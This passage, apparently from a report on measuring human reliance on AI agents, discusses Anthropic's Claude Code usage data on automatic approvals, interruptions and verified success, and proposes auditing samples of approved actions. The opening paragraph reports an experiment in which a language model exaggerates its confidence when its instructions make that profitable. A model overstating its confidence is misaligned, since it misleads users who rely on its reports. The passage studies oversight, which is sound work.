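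The study used a formula that updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule as the user, with no human participants, and calculated the losses from the model's reports. The experiment is evidence that a language model can exaggerate when its instructions make that profitable, but not that products on sale do so. To find out how people respond, an experimenter could show two groups the same answers with different confidence reports. One group would see the reports a model gives when asked directly, and the other would see those it gives when it earns a fee for being used.

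### Records of real use

Companies can observe reliance on a larger scale than laboratories can. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands, and its users can approve each action or let it proceed automatically. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports Anthropic's finding that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share was over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

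Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) interprets the rise in automatic approval as trust building up gradually, but adds that some users may just have been configuring the product to their preferences. The experienced users may also have been more trusting from the start, because people who disliked the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session. The rise in interruptions is ambiguous too, because users who approve each action can refuse a bad one, while users who have turned approvals off have to interrupt the agent to stop it.

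Approvals are weak evidence of a user's judgement. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of requests and warns that reviewing them can become a habit. If 3% of requests were harmful, a user who read everything and refused exactly those would have the same approval rate as one who refused a random 3% without reading anything, and so approved 97% of the harmful ones. A more autonomous mode is now the default on several plans, so the settings in later records may reflect Anthropic's choice more than the user's.

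Adding a measure of success helps only partly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that the agent took about 12 actions per instruction from experts and five from novices. Novices' sessions ended in "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate expertise. These results would fit with experts relying on the agent more because they could direct it better. But an AI model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so users who wrote clear instructions may have been rated higher on both.

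Anthropic also says that it can't observe what happened after a session, such as whether anyone used the code. Verified success required a sign such as a passed test, saved work or the user's confirmation. The flawed employee models in Ma and colleagues' study might well have met that standard, because the people who made them hadn't noticed anything wrong.

### Adapting the method

Much of the laboratory method works for these agents with small changes. An experimenter can still ask people what they expect before they see any results, have them give their own answers first on short tasks, and repeat the questions over time. She can ask for separate estimates of the agent's accuracy on several kinds of task, rather than a single overall one, and include some kinds the participant has never seen it do. She can then compare each estimate with the agent's results on a random sample of tasks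 of that kind. She should record which version of the agent people used and collect new estimates after every update.

For long tasks, the experimenter also needs independent experts to judge the finished work, preferably experts who don't know how much the person relied on the agent. If the work is then used, a later check can find faults the experts missed.

Companies could make their usage records more informative by checking a random sample of the actions users approve. Suppose users approve 9,700 of 10,000 requests and refuse 300. Experts examine 500 of the approved actions and find that 10 were harmful, which suggests that about 194 of all the approved actions were harmful. They also examine the 300 refusals and find that 180 would have been harmful. Users therefore stopped about 180 of 374 harmful actions, or 48%, whereas refusing 3% of requests at random would have stopped about 3%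 of the harmful ones. Because the experts found only 10 harmful actions in the sample, the true figure could be from about a third to two-thirds, but even that range is a much better measure of users' judgement than the 97% approval rate.
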